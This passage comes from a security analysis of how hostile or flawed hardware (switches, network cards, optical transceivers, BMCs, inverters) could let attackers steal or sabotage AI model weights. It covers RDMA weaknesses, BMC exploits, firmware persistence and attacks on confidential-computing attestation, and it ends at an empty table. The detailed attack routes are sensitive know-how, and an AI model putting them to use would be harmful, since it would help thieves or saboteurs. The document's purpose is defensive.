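A state can also send hostile updates through a supplier that isn't cooperating with it. Nevo recounts how hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the update system of SolarWinds, an American software company over which Russia had no legal power. About 18,000 organizations downloaded the tampered update, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them, including several US government departments, for closer attention. Nobody noticed for roughly 14 months.

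Counting intrusions by brand somewhat exaggerates the point. Western networks run mostly on Western equipment, and the United States and several of its allies have kept Huawei out of 5G, so most break-ins that Western agencies discover will involve Western devices. A supplier's technician who abuses legitimate access also leaves fewer traces than a hacker who exploits a flaw, as the missing records at KPN illustrate. Operators can patch a known flaw, but they cannot easily stop taking updates from a vendor they depend on.

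The two arguments are easier to reconcile than their proponents tend to admit. A supplier's nationality affects how easily its home state can get in, but has little bearing on whether other states can or on the quality of the equipment. In the telecom cases, the home state's advantage came mainly from the supplier's continuing access after the sale, through updates and maintenance. If a Chinese manufacturer provided remote support for a switch in an AI data center, the operator would be in much the same position as KPN. For an optical transceiver that nobody services after installation, the main concern about the manufacturer is a factory implant, and the telecom disputes have not produced a confirmed example of one.

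Salt Typhoon's methods also depend on devices that outsiders can reach. A well-isolated cluster has few of those, so the campaign is weaker evidence about the risks there.

### How firmly each case stands

The strength of the evidence varies greatly between cases, and some cases are well supported only in part. "Documented" here means that the company concerned, a government agency or an authentic internal document supports the claim, even if the accused party does not accept it.

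| Standing | Claim | Basis | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documented | The NSA put implants in equipment in transit and entered Huawei's network | Leaked NSA documents | The full scale |
| Documented | Someone added code to Juniper's firewalls | Juniper's own announcement | A confirmed culprit |
| Documented | BlackTech, Salt Typhoon and the FortiGate hackers used Western devices | Advisories from several governments | China's acceptance of responsibility |
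| Documented | Huawei's staff could listen to KPN's customers in 2009 | Capgemini's report, which KPN acknowledges but whose conclusions it contests | Evidence that anyone listened |
| Documented | The Port Moresby center was open to interception | A government-commissioned review, known through the press | Evidence of intent or of a theft |
| Reported from unnamed sources | African Union servers sent data to Shanghai for five years | African Union insiders | The method, and any proof of Huawei's involvement |
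| Reported from unnamed sources | A Huawei update spied on an Australian network in 2012 | Former officials, one of whom confirmed it by name | The code, and confirmation from the operator |
| Reported from unnamed sources | Chinese hackers held data that Huawei could access at KPN | Two AIVD employees | Any published evidence |
| Disputed | Chinese agents put spy chips on Supermicro's motherboards | Bloomberg's 17 sources | A chip |

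## What could a compromised switch, network card or optical module see or change?

The telecom equipment in those disputes carried calls and messages, whereas the network inside an AI cluster carries all or part of the model itself. How much of the model passes through a given device depends on what the cluster is doing and how its engineers have divided the work.

### What crosses the network

A frontier model is too large for one GPU, and training it on one server would take far too long, so engineers divide both the model and the work among thousands of GPUs.

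| Traffic | When it crosses the network | What a complete recording would give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | Every training step | The changes to the weights |
| Activations | Constantly, if GPUs divide up the model's layers | Traces of the text in process; at best an imitation of the model |
| Pieces of the weights | Every training step, in many systems | The whole model, once someone assembles the pieces |
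| Checkpoints | At intervals during training | The whole model |
| Weights loaded for inference | When a server starts or gets a new version | The whole finished model |

Each weight has one gradient value. In the simplest training method, the new weights equal the old weights minus a small multiple of the gradient. A thief who already had a full copy of the weights and knew the training settings could use the gradients to keep the copy up to date. A thief without a copy would need to record the gradients from every step, and would still lack the random starting weights. For a hypothetical model with a trillion two-byte weights, the gradients come to 2 terabytes per step, or 200,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps, so anyone is unlikely to steal a model this way.

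Activations are the intermediate results that one layer of a model passes to the next. They contain no weights, but they can reveal something about users' requests or the training text. Someone who collected enough activations, along with the model's answers, might be able to train an approximate copy of the model, though they would have to pay for the training.

Model weights often cross the network during training. To save memory, many training systems have each GPU store only a slice of the weights and fetch the other slices when required. If the weights are split across all the GPUs, the network cards in a single server together receive nearly the whole model at every step. However, engineers often confine the heaviest exchanges to the faster links within a server or rack, in which case a switch elsewhere in the building may carry little except gradients. Reinforcement learning also sends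 weights over the network, because the GPUs that generate practice answers must receive updated weights from the GPUs that train on those answers.

Weights are easiest to steal from network traffic when servers save checkpoints or load a model for inference, because the thief wouldn't have to capture pieces of them in the middle of a calculation. Many servers write parts of a checkpoint in parallel, so a device on one link handles only a fraction of it, while a device next to the storage system may handle all of it. An inference server keeps the weights in its GPUs' memory after loading them, so until it restarts or the operator releases a new version, an observer on the network would mostly see requests, answers and activations.

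### Why these networks trust their members

Most of this traffic moves by remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, the receiving machine's operating system handles each message. With RDMA, a program sets aside a region of its memory and gives a program on another machine the region's address and an access key. The other machine's network card includes the key in its requests, and the receiving card checks the key, then reads or writes the memory directly. Software on the processor takes part only in tasks such as opening and closing a connection (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, *Bedrock*, 2022). *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) reports delays of millionths of a second and speeds above 100 gigabits per second.

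RDMA also bypasses the operating system's security checks. That mattered little in the private supercomputing clusters where the technique first spread, because one organization owned all the machines. Its security came under closer scrutiny once public clouds adopted it and unrelated customers began sharing the hardware. The usual encryption for web traffic doesn't protect RDMA traffic, because that encryption runs in the software that RDMA skips. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that the lack of encryption can largely confine RDMA to traffic inside a cluster.

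In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues pointed out that the access keys are weak protection because they travel inside the messages. An attacker on the network can read the data and alter it in transit. If that data is program code, the attacker can run their own code on the receiving machine.

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined the security mechanisms of InfiniBand, a widely used RDMA design, and its Ethernet version, RoCE. It found them insufficient against attackers both in the network and on the connected machines. The team's attacks included unauthorized memory access and denial of service. In a talk, Taranov (2021) reported ten vulnerabilities, six of which the team had turned into working attacks, and eight countermeasures.

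*NeVerMore* (2022) showed that a user without administrative rights could insert packets into other programs' connections on the same network card, including connections to networked storage, where checkpoints are kept. This worked even when IPsec, a common encryption standard, protected the connection, because the attacker was already on the machine.

Intruders may also leave little evidence. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* (2020) describes data accesses that nobody can audit, and Xing, Hsu and colleagues list the lack of an audit trail among RDMA's main weaknesses. An operator who suspected a theft could, like KPN, lack the records to confirm it or rule it out.

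Taranov lists several proposed fixes: a packet format that identifies the sender more precisely, programs that authenticate each other, and network equipment that detects forged packets, as Bedrock does with programmable switches. Taranov's group also designed sRDMA, a protocol in which the network cards authenticate and encrypt messages.

The standard has changed little since then. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes the Ethernet version as exposing address information and packet contents, and *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* reported in May 2026 that RDMA had no built-in encryption. But many network cards can now encrypt traffic in hardware, with protocols such as Google's PSP, so an operator who buys these cards and turns encryption on can get protection that the standard does not provide.

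Much of this research focused on shared clouds. A developer with its own training cluster has fewer untrusted users to worry about, but a hostile switch would be in the same position as ReDMArk's network attackers from the day it was installed. The fixes also require trusting some of the equipment. Encryption on the network card protects data from the switch but not from the card's manufacturer. Bedrock instead requires trusting the switch.

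### How far each device reaches

A network card has the greatest reach of the three devices. It has direct access to the server's main memory, and in AI servers it commonly fetches data straight from the GPUs' memory too. A hostile card might therefore reach weights that never cross the network. Modern processors contain a unit that restricts which memory each device may use, and a careful operator turns it on. The card still needs access to whatever the server sends, which during training includes gradients and often weights. Some cards are small computers with their own operating system, which leaves plenty of room for a hidden program.

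A switch handles traffic from many servers at once and can copy, redirect, delay, drop or change it. RDMA packets include a checksum that catches accidental damage, but a switch can change a packet and recompute the checksum because doing so requires no secret. A switch has no direct connection to a server's memory, but unencrypted RDMA requests expose their access keys to it. ReDMArk's results suggest that a hostile switch could use this position to access memory that nobody meant to send. Some switches in AI clusters also add up gradients to save time. They need the gradients in plaintext, and a hostile switch could return a wrong sum.

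An optical transceiver handles a single link. Faster modules contain a signal processor that cleans up the electrical pulses. A standard module doesn't need to read packets, so it handles weights and user requests the same way, as a stream of bits. It also has a small controller with its own firmware. The controller communicates with the switch or server over a separate two-wire connection defined in an industry standard, OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)*.

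A compromised optical transceiver gives an attacker less reach than a compromised switch or network card, but the number of transceivers in a cluster partly makes up for this. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 systems needs nearly 18,500 of them, and eight of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese.

Some transceivers can read packets. Microchip, an American chipmaker, offers a module design with a chip that customers can reprogram after installation. Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues (2025), in *FlexSFP*, used a commercial module of this type to rewrite the source addresses of outgoing packets at 10 gigabits per second, which took about a sixth of the chip's logic. The module drew about 1.5 watts, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary one, and they estimated that it would cost $250 to $300 to make.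 They wanted a cheap way to add functions such as firewalls to old switches. They also sketched a module that could send traffic of its own, but did not build it.

A transceiver can hold a packet processor and still fit the socket, at least at 10 gigabits per second. Many of the modules in AI clusters run at 800 gigabits per second. Tulumello and colleagues name size, power and heat as the obstacles to faster versions, and they consider deep inspection of packet contents out of scope even for the 10-gigabit module. That module's 16 megabytes of flash memory would hold less than a fifth of a millisecond of traffic from an 800-gigabit link. These limits will probably loosen, because faster modules are larger and can draw more power, and chips keep improving.

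### The argument over optical transceivers

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers. The commission was still considering the ban in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. The stated aim is to keep Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service, according to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). People on both sides tend to argue about all three threats at once, although each would require something different from the module.

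Disruption is the most plausible harm from a compromised optical module. A module that fails cuts its link, and a manufacturer that controls the firmware could presumably make many modules fail together. *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) quotes the geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman, who warns of compromised firmware updates, falsified diagnostic information and delayed replacements. A supplier could delay replacements without an implant. *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* reports that two network equipment vendors, speaking anonymously to Fierce Network, suspected the government's real concern was dependence on Chinese supply.

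To install malware on its host, a module would have to send harmful data that the host's software mishandles. *Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, from the investment newsletter Irrational Analysis, argues that only a completely incompetent operator would let this happen. That seems too confident, since even careful operators depend on software with flaws they don't know about. In February 2026, the industry body behind the management standard began a project to add authentication, encryption and integrity protection to the exchanges between module and host (OIF, 2026). OIF attributes the work to demand for encryption inside modules and to certification requirements, and does not mention any attack.

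Experts disagree most about theft. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy specialist at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. Tsukerman points to the firmware, memory and management interfaces in modern modules. But Aman Mahapatra, chief strategy officer of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech, told Schuman that a transceiver is "a comparatively dumb device" and that the near-term espionage risk from the Chinese modules now on sale is small. He thinks security chiefs would do better to spend their money on defending against software supply chain attacks and stolen identities.

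Mahapatra's argument is more convincing for today's modules. Some other reassurances are weaker. Irrational Analysis claims that servers encrypt all data before it reaches the transceiver, but the RDMA research shows that operators cannot take this for granted. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) notes that Chinese manufacturers rely on signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. A Chinese manufacturer that wanted to copy data would therefore probably have to add or replace a chip, which is harder than changing its own firmware but not impossible for a state.

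In May 2026 OIF started work on a common approach to encryption inside optical modules that run at 1.6 terabits per second. A module that encrypts traffic has to handle the plaintext and the keys, so buyers would have to trust its manufacturer more than they do now.

*U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), a reply in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objects that Washington has offered no evidence for any of these threats. On the public record, this is correct. No one has publicly demonstrated a data center transceiver that copies model weights, infects its host or shuts down on its manufacturer's orders, and the analysts and consultants in Schuman's article considered the concern valid but hypothetical. The FlexSFP prototype comes closest, but its designers openly built the processing into the module.

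### Getting the data out of the building

A device that could read every weight would still have to send a copy somewhere. A transceiver can pass signals only to the equipment at either end of its link, and that equipment will discard anything that isn't valid traffic. Fierce Network reports that taking data out through a transceiver is "not very easy". A switch can address any machine its network connects to, but in NVIDIA's design the GPUs' network has no outside connection.

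*Reflecthernet* (2026) demonstrates an attack that steals data by radio, without using the network. It relies on an implant in a copper Ethernet cable, which a manufacturer or distributor could install. The implant does nothing until someone directs a radio signal at it, and then the reflected signal reveals the data in the cable. In an office, the attack recovered nearly all of the data from 3 meters away.

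The method is much better suited to stealing passwords than weights. The cable in that experiment carried 100 megabits per second. At that rate, copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours, and someone would have to keep a receiver within a few meters of the cable throughout. An 800-gigabit link carries 8,000 times as much data per second, and nobody has publicly shown a radio implant that can keep up with one.

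Links between buildings are more exposed than links inside them. If a developer spreads training over several sites, gradients and perhaps weights leave the premises during normal training, and anyone who can reach the fiber may be able to record them without needing a hostile component. OIF describes encryption as a requirement on links that face a metropolitan network. Inside the building, the most suspect network devices are probably those between the storage system and the outside connection, because they may handle whole checkpoints and also have a way to send them out.

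## How much control do shared management systems and firmware give?

A hostile switch or network card can access mainly the data that passes through it or that its server lets it read. A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) handles none of the model's traffic, but an attacker who controls it has more power because they can choose what software the server runs.

### What a BMC controls

A data center has too many servers for someone to walk over every time one crashes, so administrators log in to baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from another room or another country. Each BMC has its own processor, memory, firmware, network connection and standby power.

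| Function | Ordinary use | What an intruder could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power control | Restart a crashed server | Shut servers down, or restart them over and over |
| Remote console | See the screen and type as if at the keyboard | Change the startup settings |
| Virtual drives | Install an operating system from a file stored elsewhere | Start the server with software of their own |
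| Firmware updates | Fix flaws in the BMC and the server | Install altered firmware |
| Sensors and hardware settings | Watch temperature, voltage and fan speed | On some machines, damage parts by raising the voltage |

An operating system controls which users can read which files and which programs can run, but only once it has started. A baseboard management controller (BMC) can change the firmware that starts the operating system, or start a different system instead. Antivirus and monitoring programs run inside the operating system, so they normally cannot detect what the BMC is doing. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warned that attackers could use it to control a critical server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools.

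NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers tested BMC firmware from AMI, an American firm that supplies many server makers. They found 18 flaws and built working attacks for nine. Some of the attacks required a BMC login, but at least one did not. Once they controlled the BMC, the researchers got a command line on the server's main operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, a feature that lets only signed software start, was off on the test machine, but they confirmed that they could disable it from the BMC. The server's disk was unencrypted, so they could read its files. The firmware also lacked several memory-attack protections that NVIDIA considers basic in modern systems.

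A server can normally read the weights it loads, so an intruder who takes over its baseboard management controller (BMC) may be able to read them too. The accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues propose would prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted whenever they are outside the chip, but the intruder could still turn the server off.

### One management network, many vendors

In NVIDIA's design, the management network that connects the BMCs also serves switches, storage and power units. Some operators add the cooling controllers so that one team can monitor everything from one screen. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* notes that central management software lets administrators manage many servers remotely, and that hackers can abuse it.

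Any device on a shared network can try to contact every other device unless the operator blocks the connection. A power unit in a rack has no authority over the servers, but someone who takes it over can use it to send messages to the servers' BMCs over the shared network. Operators often leave BMCs poorly defended because they assume that nobody hostile can reach them. The security of a well-maintained server may then depend on a cheap device whose manufacturer stopped issuing updates years ago.

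An intruder can also move from one BMC to others. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that someone who compromises a single BMC could spread across a management network and force thousands of servers to restart continually until staff intervene in person. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, and it presents this as a possibility without an example. Still, the scenario requires only functions that BMCs have by design, and far fewer restarts could halt a training run.

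Stolen data could also leave through the management network. Administrators often work from other sites, so this network is more likely than the GPUs' own network to have a path out of the building. A BMC's network port commonly runs at 1 gigabit per second, which is slow for a data center but enough to carry a terabyte in a little over two hours at full rate.

### A flaw that attackers used

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. An attacker who could reach the BMC over a network could get full administrative control without a username or password. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium lists AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use the firmware.

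On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to fix it or stop using the product. CISA cited "evidence of active exploitation" but did not identify the attackers or their victims, so the entry does not show whether anyone used the flaw against an AI developer.

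Keeping BMCs on an isolated network protected an operator from outsiders, but not from an attacker who already controlled a device on that network. A hostile component on the network gives an attacker that access from the start, so if the BMC had a flaw like this one, the attacker would not need an implant in the BMC itself.

The case also weakens the usual advice to buy from several suppliers. A buyer who splits an order between two server brands may get AMI's firmware, and the same flaw, from both. A ban on Chinese brands would not have helped either, since AMI is American. Eclypsium had reported serious flaws in MegaRAC in 2022 and 2023, including another way to bypass the login.

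### Firmware that survives a clean installation

Reinstalling a server's operating system doesn't change the BMC's firmware, which is stored on a separate memory chip on the motherboard. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack it called Cloudborne on "bare-metal" cloud servers, whole physical machines that a provider rents to one customer after another. An attacker could implant malicious BMC firmware that stayed in place when the machine passed to the next customer. AI developers who rent whole servers face the same risk from earlier tenants and have to rely on the cloud provider to restore the firmware between rentals.

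In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported finding malware, which it named iLOBleed, in the firmware of iLO, the management controller in servers from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Attackers had used it to wipe the disks of Iranian organizations. The malware also blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting that they had been installed, so an administrator who tried to remove it with an update would have thought the update had worked. Amnpardaz did not establish who was responsible.

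The signature check on new firmware should prevent such implants, but Supermicro's experience suggests it is hard to implement correctly. In January 2025 the company patched a flaw, found by an NVIDIA researcher, that let altered firmware pass the check. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit the flaw, but could then gain lasting control of both the BMC and the server's operating system.

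The firmware security company Binarly got around the patch. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the new flaw and a similar one in other Supermicro products. The second flaw also let altered software run despite the board's "root of trust", a hardware-backed check on the firmware, because that check covered only part of the startup process. Supermicro issued new patches, and Binarly got around those too.

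Patches released in January 2026 closed the flaws after more than a year and three rounds of fixes. Ivanov (2026) confirmed in *Have you patched?* that the patches worked, but had two reservations. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys. On one board, the new check ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the more protected environment used previously, so an intruder with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it.

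These look like ordinary engineering mistakes, and an intruder needed administrator access to exploit them. They mainly let an intruder turn a temporary break-in into a permanent one. An intruder who can replace a BMC's firmware has little need for an extra chip of the kind Bloomberg described in 2018, and a buyer would not find altered firmware by inspecting the board for added parts.

### Power and cooling equipment

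A typical data center has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over from the grid during an outage until the generators start. An inverter in the UPS turns direct current from its batteries into the alternating current that most equipment runs on. Solar farms and grid batteries also use inverters, and most of the world's inverters come from China.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. The article, republished by TechCentral, relies on two unnamed people. One of them said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The sources warned that someone could use these devices to bypass firewalls and switch equipment off.

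Much of this is unconfirmed. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and Reuters could not learn how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discovery. pv magazine (2025), a solar trade publication, said it could not verify the report. China's embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing" the country's infrastructure achievements but did not address the devices.

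The US Department of Energy's reply to Reuters is the closest thing to official support for the report. A spokesman said that manufacturers often fail to disclose and document what their products can do, and that undisclosed functions "may not have malicious intent". This is plausible, because a manufacturer may use one circuit board in several products and leave a radio on it that only some of them need. It seems more likely that undocumented parts exist, as the report says, than that anyone put them there for sabotage.

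Hidden radios would be a serious problem for an AI data center, whatever their purpose. An operator might disconnect its management network from the internet but attach to it a battery system with an unlisted cellular radio. The radio could then connect the network to the outside, bypassing the firewall. If the battery system has no data connection to the computers, the radio threatens the power supply but not the weights.

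In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made inverters on its Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. In its notice, the FCC (2026) cited the inverters' remote connections, which could let foreign firms turn them off or use them to collect data. It did not mention undocumented devices, so the listing does not confirm the Reuters report. Inverters are built to allow remote access for updates and maintenance, so a manufacturer may already be able to disrupt them without a hidden radio.

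The listing does little to protect data centers. On August 20, after a further determination by the Department of War, the FCC (2026) narrowed it to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can have a remote connection, wired or wireless. The department reasoned that other inverters pose only "local impacts" that their owners can generally manage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concluded that ordinary data center UPS systems and rectifiers (which convert alternating current to direct current) are less likely to fall under the revised ban. The restrictions also apply only to new models. The FCC said owners could keep using equipment they already had, and retailers could keep selling models it had already approved.

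The department's reasoning makes sense for the grid, which would be barely affected if one building lost power. But the outage would matter a great deal to a developer with a training run in that building, so protecting a data center's own power supply is still up to the operator.

The strictest draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, bans wireless devices from rooms that hold protected systems and requires shielding against radio signals, which should also block signals from a hidden radio inside those rooms. But batteries and cooling plants are often elsewhere on the site, and the draft lists the isolation of power and cooling shared between protected areas as an open question.

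### What each protective measure stops

In joint advice on BMCs in June 2023, CISA and the NSA wrote that operators often overlook three basic protections: stronger credentials, firmware updates and dividing the network into separate parts (CISA, 2023). Stronger credentials block an intruder who tries default or stolen passwords, but they would not have stopped anyone from using the 2025 flaw in AMI's firmware, which required no password.

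Updates fix known flaws, and most operators should install them quickly because attackers have used such flaws. The choice is harder for equipment from an adversary's supplier, which could use any update to deliver malicious code. An operator can test the update on an isolated machine first, but testing may not reveal a well-hidden malicious function. Patching a flaw that any attacker could use is probably still better than leaving it open for fear of the supplier, as long as the operator has also limited what the device can reach.

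Operators can set that limit by dividing the management network. NVIDIA recommends isolated management networks for BMCs. An operator with suspect components can go further and give each level of trust its own network, such as one for the servers that hold weights, one for switches, and one for power and cooling. A compromised cooling controller could then reach other cooling equipment but not a BMC.

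Two common shortcuts undermine this arrangement. The first is separating management traffic only through software settings on the switch, as NVIDIA's design does. Those settings give no protection if the switch is hostile, so an operator who distrusts the switches needs separate ones for management traffic. The second is letting administrators log in to all the networks from a single computer, since an intruder on that computer could cross between them.

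Cutting the management network off from the internet stops outsiders from reaching a vulnerable BMC. It also stops an implant from receiving orders or sending data over that network. Sabotage programmed in advance, for example to start on a certain date, would still work.

Signed firmware stops an intruder who lacks the manufacturer's key from installing their own code, provided the signature check works. Ivanov also recommends downloading firmware only from the manufacturer and comparing its digital fingerprint with the published one. These precautions protect against third parties but not against a hostile manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues require signed firmware and a verified startup for accelerators, but they leave startup checks on other components to existing government frameworks, and their draft does not mention BMCs by name. The omission is odd in a standard meant to defend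 against the most capable attackers, although the draft's ban on outside connections and its limits on what a server can read would contain some of the damage from a compromised BMC.

The remaining measure is to end vendors' permanent remote access, the arrangement that gave Huawei's technicians their access at KPN. Such a connection lets in the vendor's staff at any time, along with anyone who has recruited them or stolen their passwords. The SL5 draft would rule out remote maintenance because the network has no external connections. Vendors would have to come in person, and a cleared employee would escort them throughout, with everything they did logged.

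Few commercial operators would accept that for every pump and power unit, because repairs would take longer and outages are expensive. Less drastically, the operator can open a connection for one job, have an employee watch the session, and close it afterward. The operator should keep the session record on its own equipment, where the vendor cannot alter it.

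## Can encryption make an untrusted network or host harmless?

An operator who cannot tell whether a switch or server is hostile can try to ensure that it handles only ciphertext and never holds the key. The switch or server then cannot reveal the weights, whoever made it. Some other device must still hold the key, because accelerators compute on plaintext.

### The encrypted path

The table follows a model from storage to the accelerator and back, along the encrypted path that Thiergart and colleagues propose in the SL5 draft.

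| Step | What an untrusted switch sees | What the operator still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine encrypts the weights and stores them | Nothing | That machine, and the system that keeps the keys |
| The storage system sends them to a server | Ciphertext | The key system |
| The server passes them to an accelerator | Nothing | The accelerator and, on current products, the server's processor |
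| The accelerator decrypts them and computes | Nothing | The accelerator, its memory and its firmware |
| Accelerators exchange weights, gradients or activations | Ciphertext, if the links are encrypted | Every accelerator in the group |
| The accelerator encrypts a checkpoint and sends it to storage | Ciphertext | The accelerator and the key system |

The accelerator must block the server from accessing the accelerator's memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring that access.

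If the accelerator does the encrypting instead of the network card, neither the card nor the server behind it needs to be trustworthy.

Good encryption also lets the receiver detect changes to a message. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a scheme that attaches a tag to each message between the processor and the GPU. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key, and the tags don't match if someone has altered the message. Both sides also count messages, so the receiver rejects a recorded message if someone sends it again. With a scheme like this on the network, a hostile switch could not alter a gradient unnoticed, but the operator would have to give up switches that add up gradients in transit.

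### Confidential computing on current accelerators

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a machine is using it. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can run a "confidential virtual machine", a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with its own key. The server's other software, and the administrators who control it, should be unable to read that memory. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

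NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation and improved it in the next, Blackwell. The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a shared area. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. With a compatible processor, Blackwell can instead encrypt the connection, which is faster. Both generations also block the baseboard management controller (BMC) from accessing customers' data and give it only basic health readings, so a compromised BMC should not be able to read weights from the GPU.

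The plaintext in the GPU's own memory is hard to reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an IBM and Ohio State University study of the H100 GPU, points out that someone who opened the chip's package to tap the memory would probably destroy it. The server's memory sits on separate modules, which are much easier to tap.

Attestation is meant to confirm that a GPU is genuine and properly configured before a developer sends it a key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU leaves the factory with a private signing key that no software can read. The GPU signs a report on its state, and an NVIDIA service compares this report and one from the server's processor with known-good values. If both reports match, the developer can release the model's decryption key to the confidential virtual machine.

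A valid attestation report shows that the GPU holds a key from NVIDIA and runs firmware that NVIDIA has approved, but not that the firmware is free of malicious code. A Chinese operator that distrusts American suppliers gains little from attestation, because the assurance comes from NVIDIA. Independent checking is also hard because most of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design from patents and the behavior of NVIDIA's software. They found that the system encrypted the bulk data but not always the control information around it.

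Confidential computing no longer slows inference much. When NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter model on its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, it reduced output by between 1 and 7.5 percent, depending on the workload. Confidential computing is less developed for training. *AI Security Priorities* notes that most current work concerns inference, although training involves equally sensitive data and checkpoints.

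### What the SL5 standard requires

For accelerators in a weight enclave, Thiergart and colleagues would require:

- a root of trust inside the accelerator, with an identity from the factory and a key store that the server cannot reach
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls, so that not even the server's administrator can override it
- encryption between accelerators, which must also verify one another without the server's help
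- protection against tampering, both for the parts that compute and for the memory, possibly by erasing the data when someone tries to break in
- a signature check on all code, including the small programs that make up a workload

The draft finds that Blackwell falls short on the second and fifth points because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the server processor's protected area, so the GPU's protection fails if that area does. The draft also says that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against, which is slightly too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only sophisticated physical attacks. They list "basic" ones as in scope, including taps on the connections to the GPU and to the server's memory.

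A third gap is that a hostile server might run approved operations, each harmless on its own, in an order that leaks data. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. The accelerator's firmware could refuse any sequence that the operator has not approved, or the operator could combine the operations into a few large programs and verify each as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either would be practical for training.

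NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, encrypts some of the links that earlier systems left unencrypted. Hopper did not encrypt the links between GPUs, and Blackwell encrypts them for groups of up to eight. VentureBeat reports that a Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. For traffic beyond the rack, NVIDIA offers encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. If the operator turns this encryption on, switches and transceivers between racks would carry only ciphertext.

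Vera Rubin still seems to depend on a trusted processor. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* quotes an NVIDIA executive who credits the rack's protection to the confidential computing feature of its Vera processors. NVIDIA makes these processors itself, so the operator no longer has to trust Intel or AMD but relies on NVIDIA even more. The rack is also harder to verify. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA said it was a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

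Ascend-CC, a 2024 research architecture for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, is the draft's example of a design that leaves the processor out. The accelerator controls its own memory isolation and checks the sequence of tasks. American developers who want the same from their suppliers will have to ask early, because such features take years to develop. Whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time is an open question listed by Thiergart and colleagues.

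### Attacks on encrypted memory

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the encrypted memory of server processors. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for AI because its attack got past NVIDIA's attestation check without breaking into the GPU. The team recorded the encrypted traffic to a server's memory. The same data always produced the same ciphertext at the same memory address, and these repetitions revealed secret keys, including the one a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign its attestation reports. With that key, the team could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and so run AI workloads without protection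 while passing NVIDIA's check.

Two attacks from September 2026 show that the problem persists. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a custom-built board that makes some of the processor's writes to memory disappear, so the processor keeps using old data. Encrypting the memory does not let the processor detect that the latest write is missing. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's processors that needs no added hardware. It interferes with how the processor sets up its memory protections, so that they appear to be in place when they are not.

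| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
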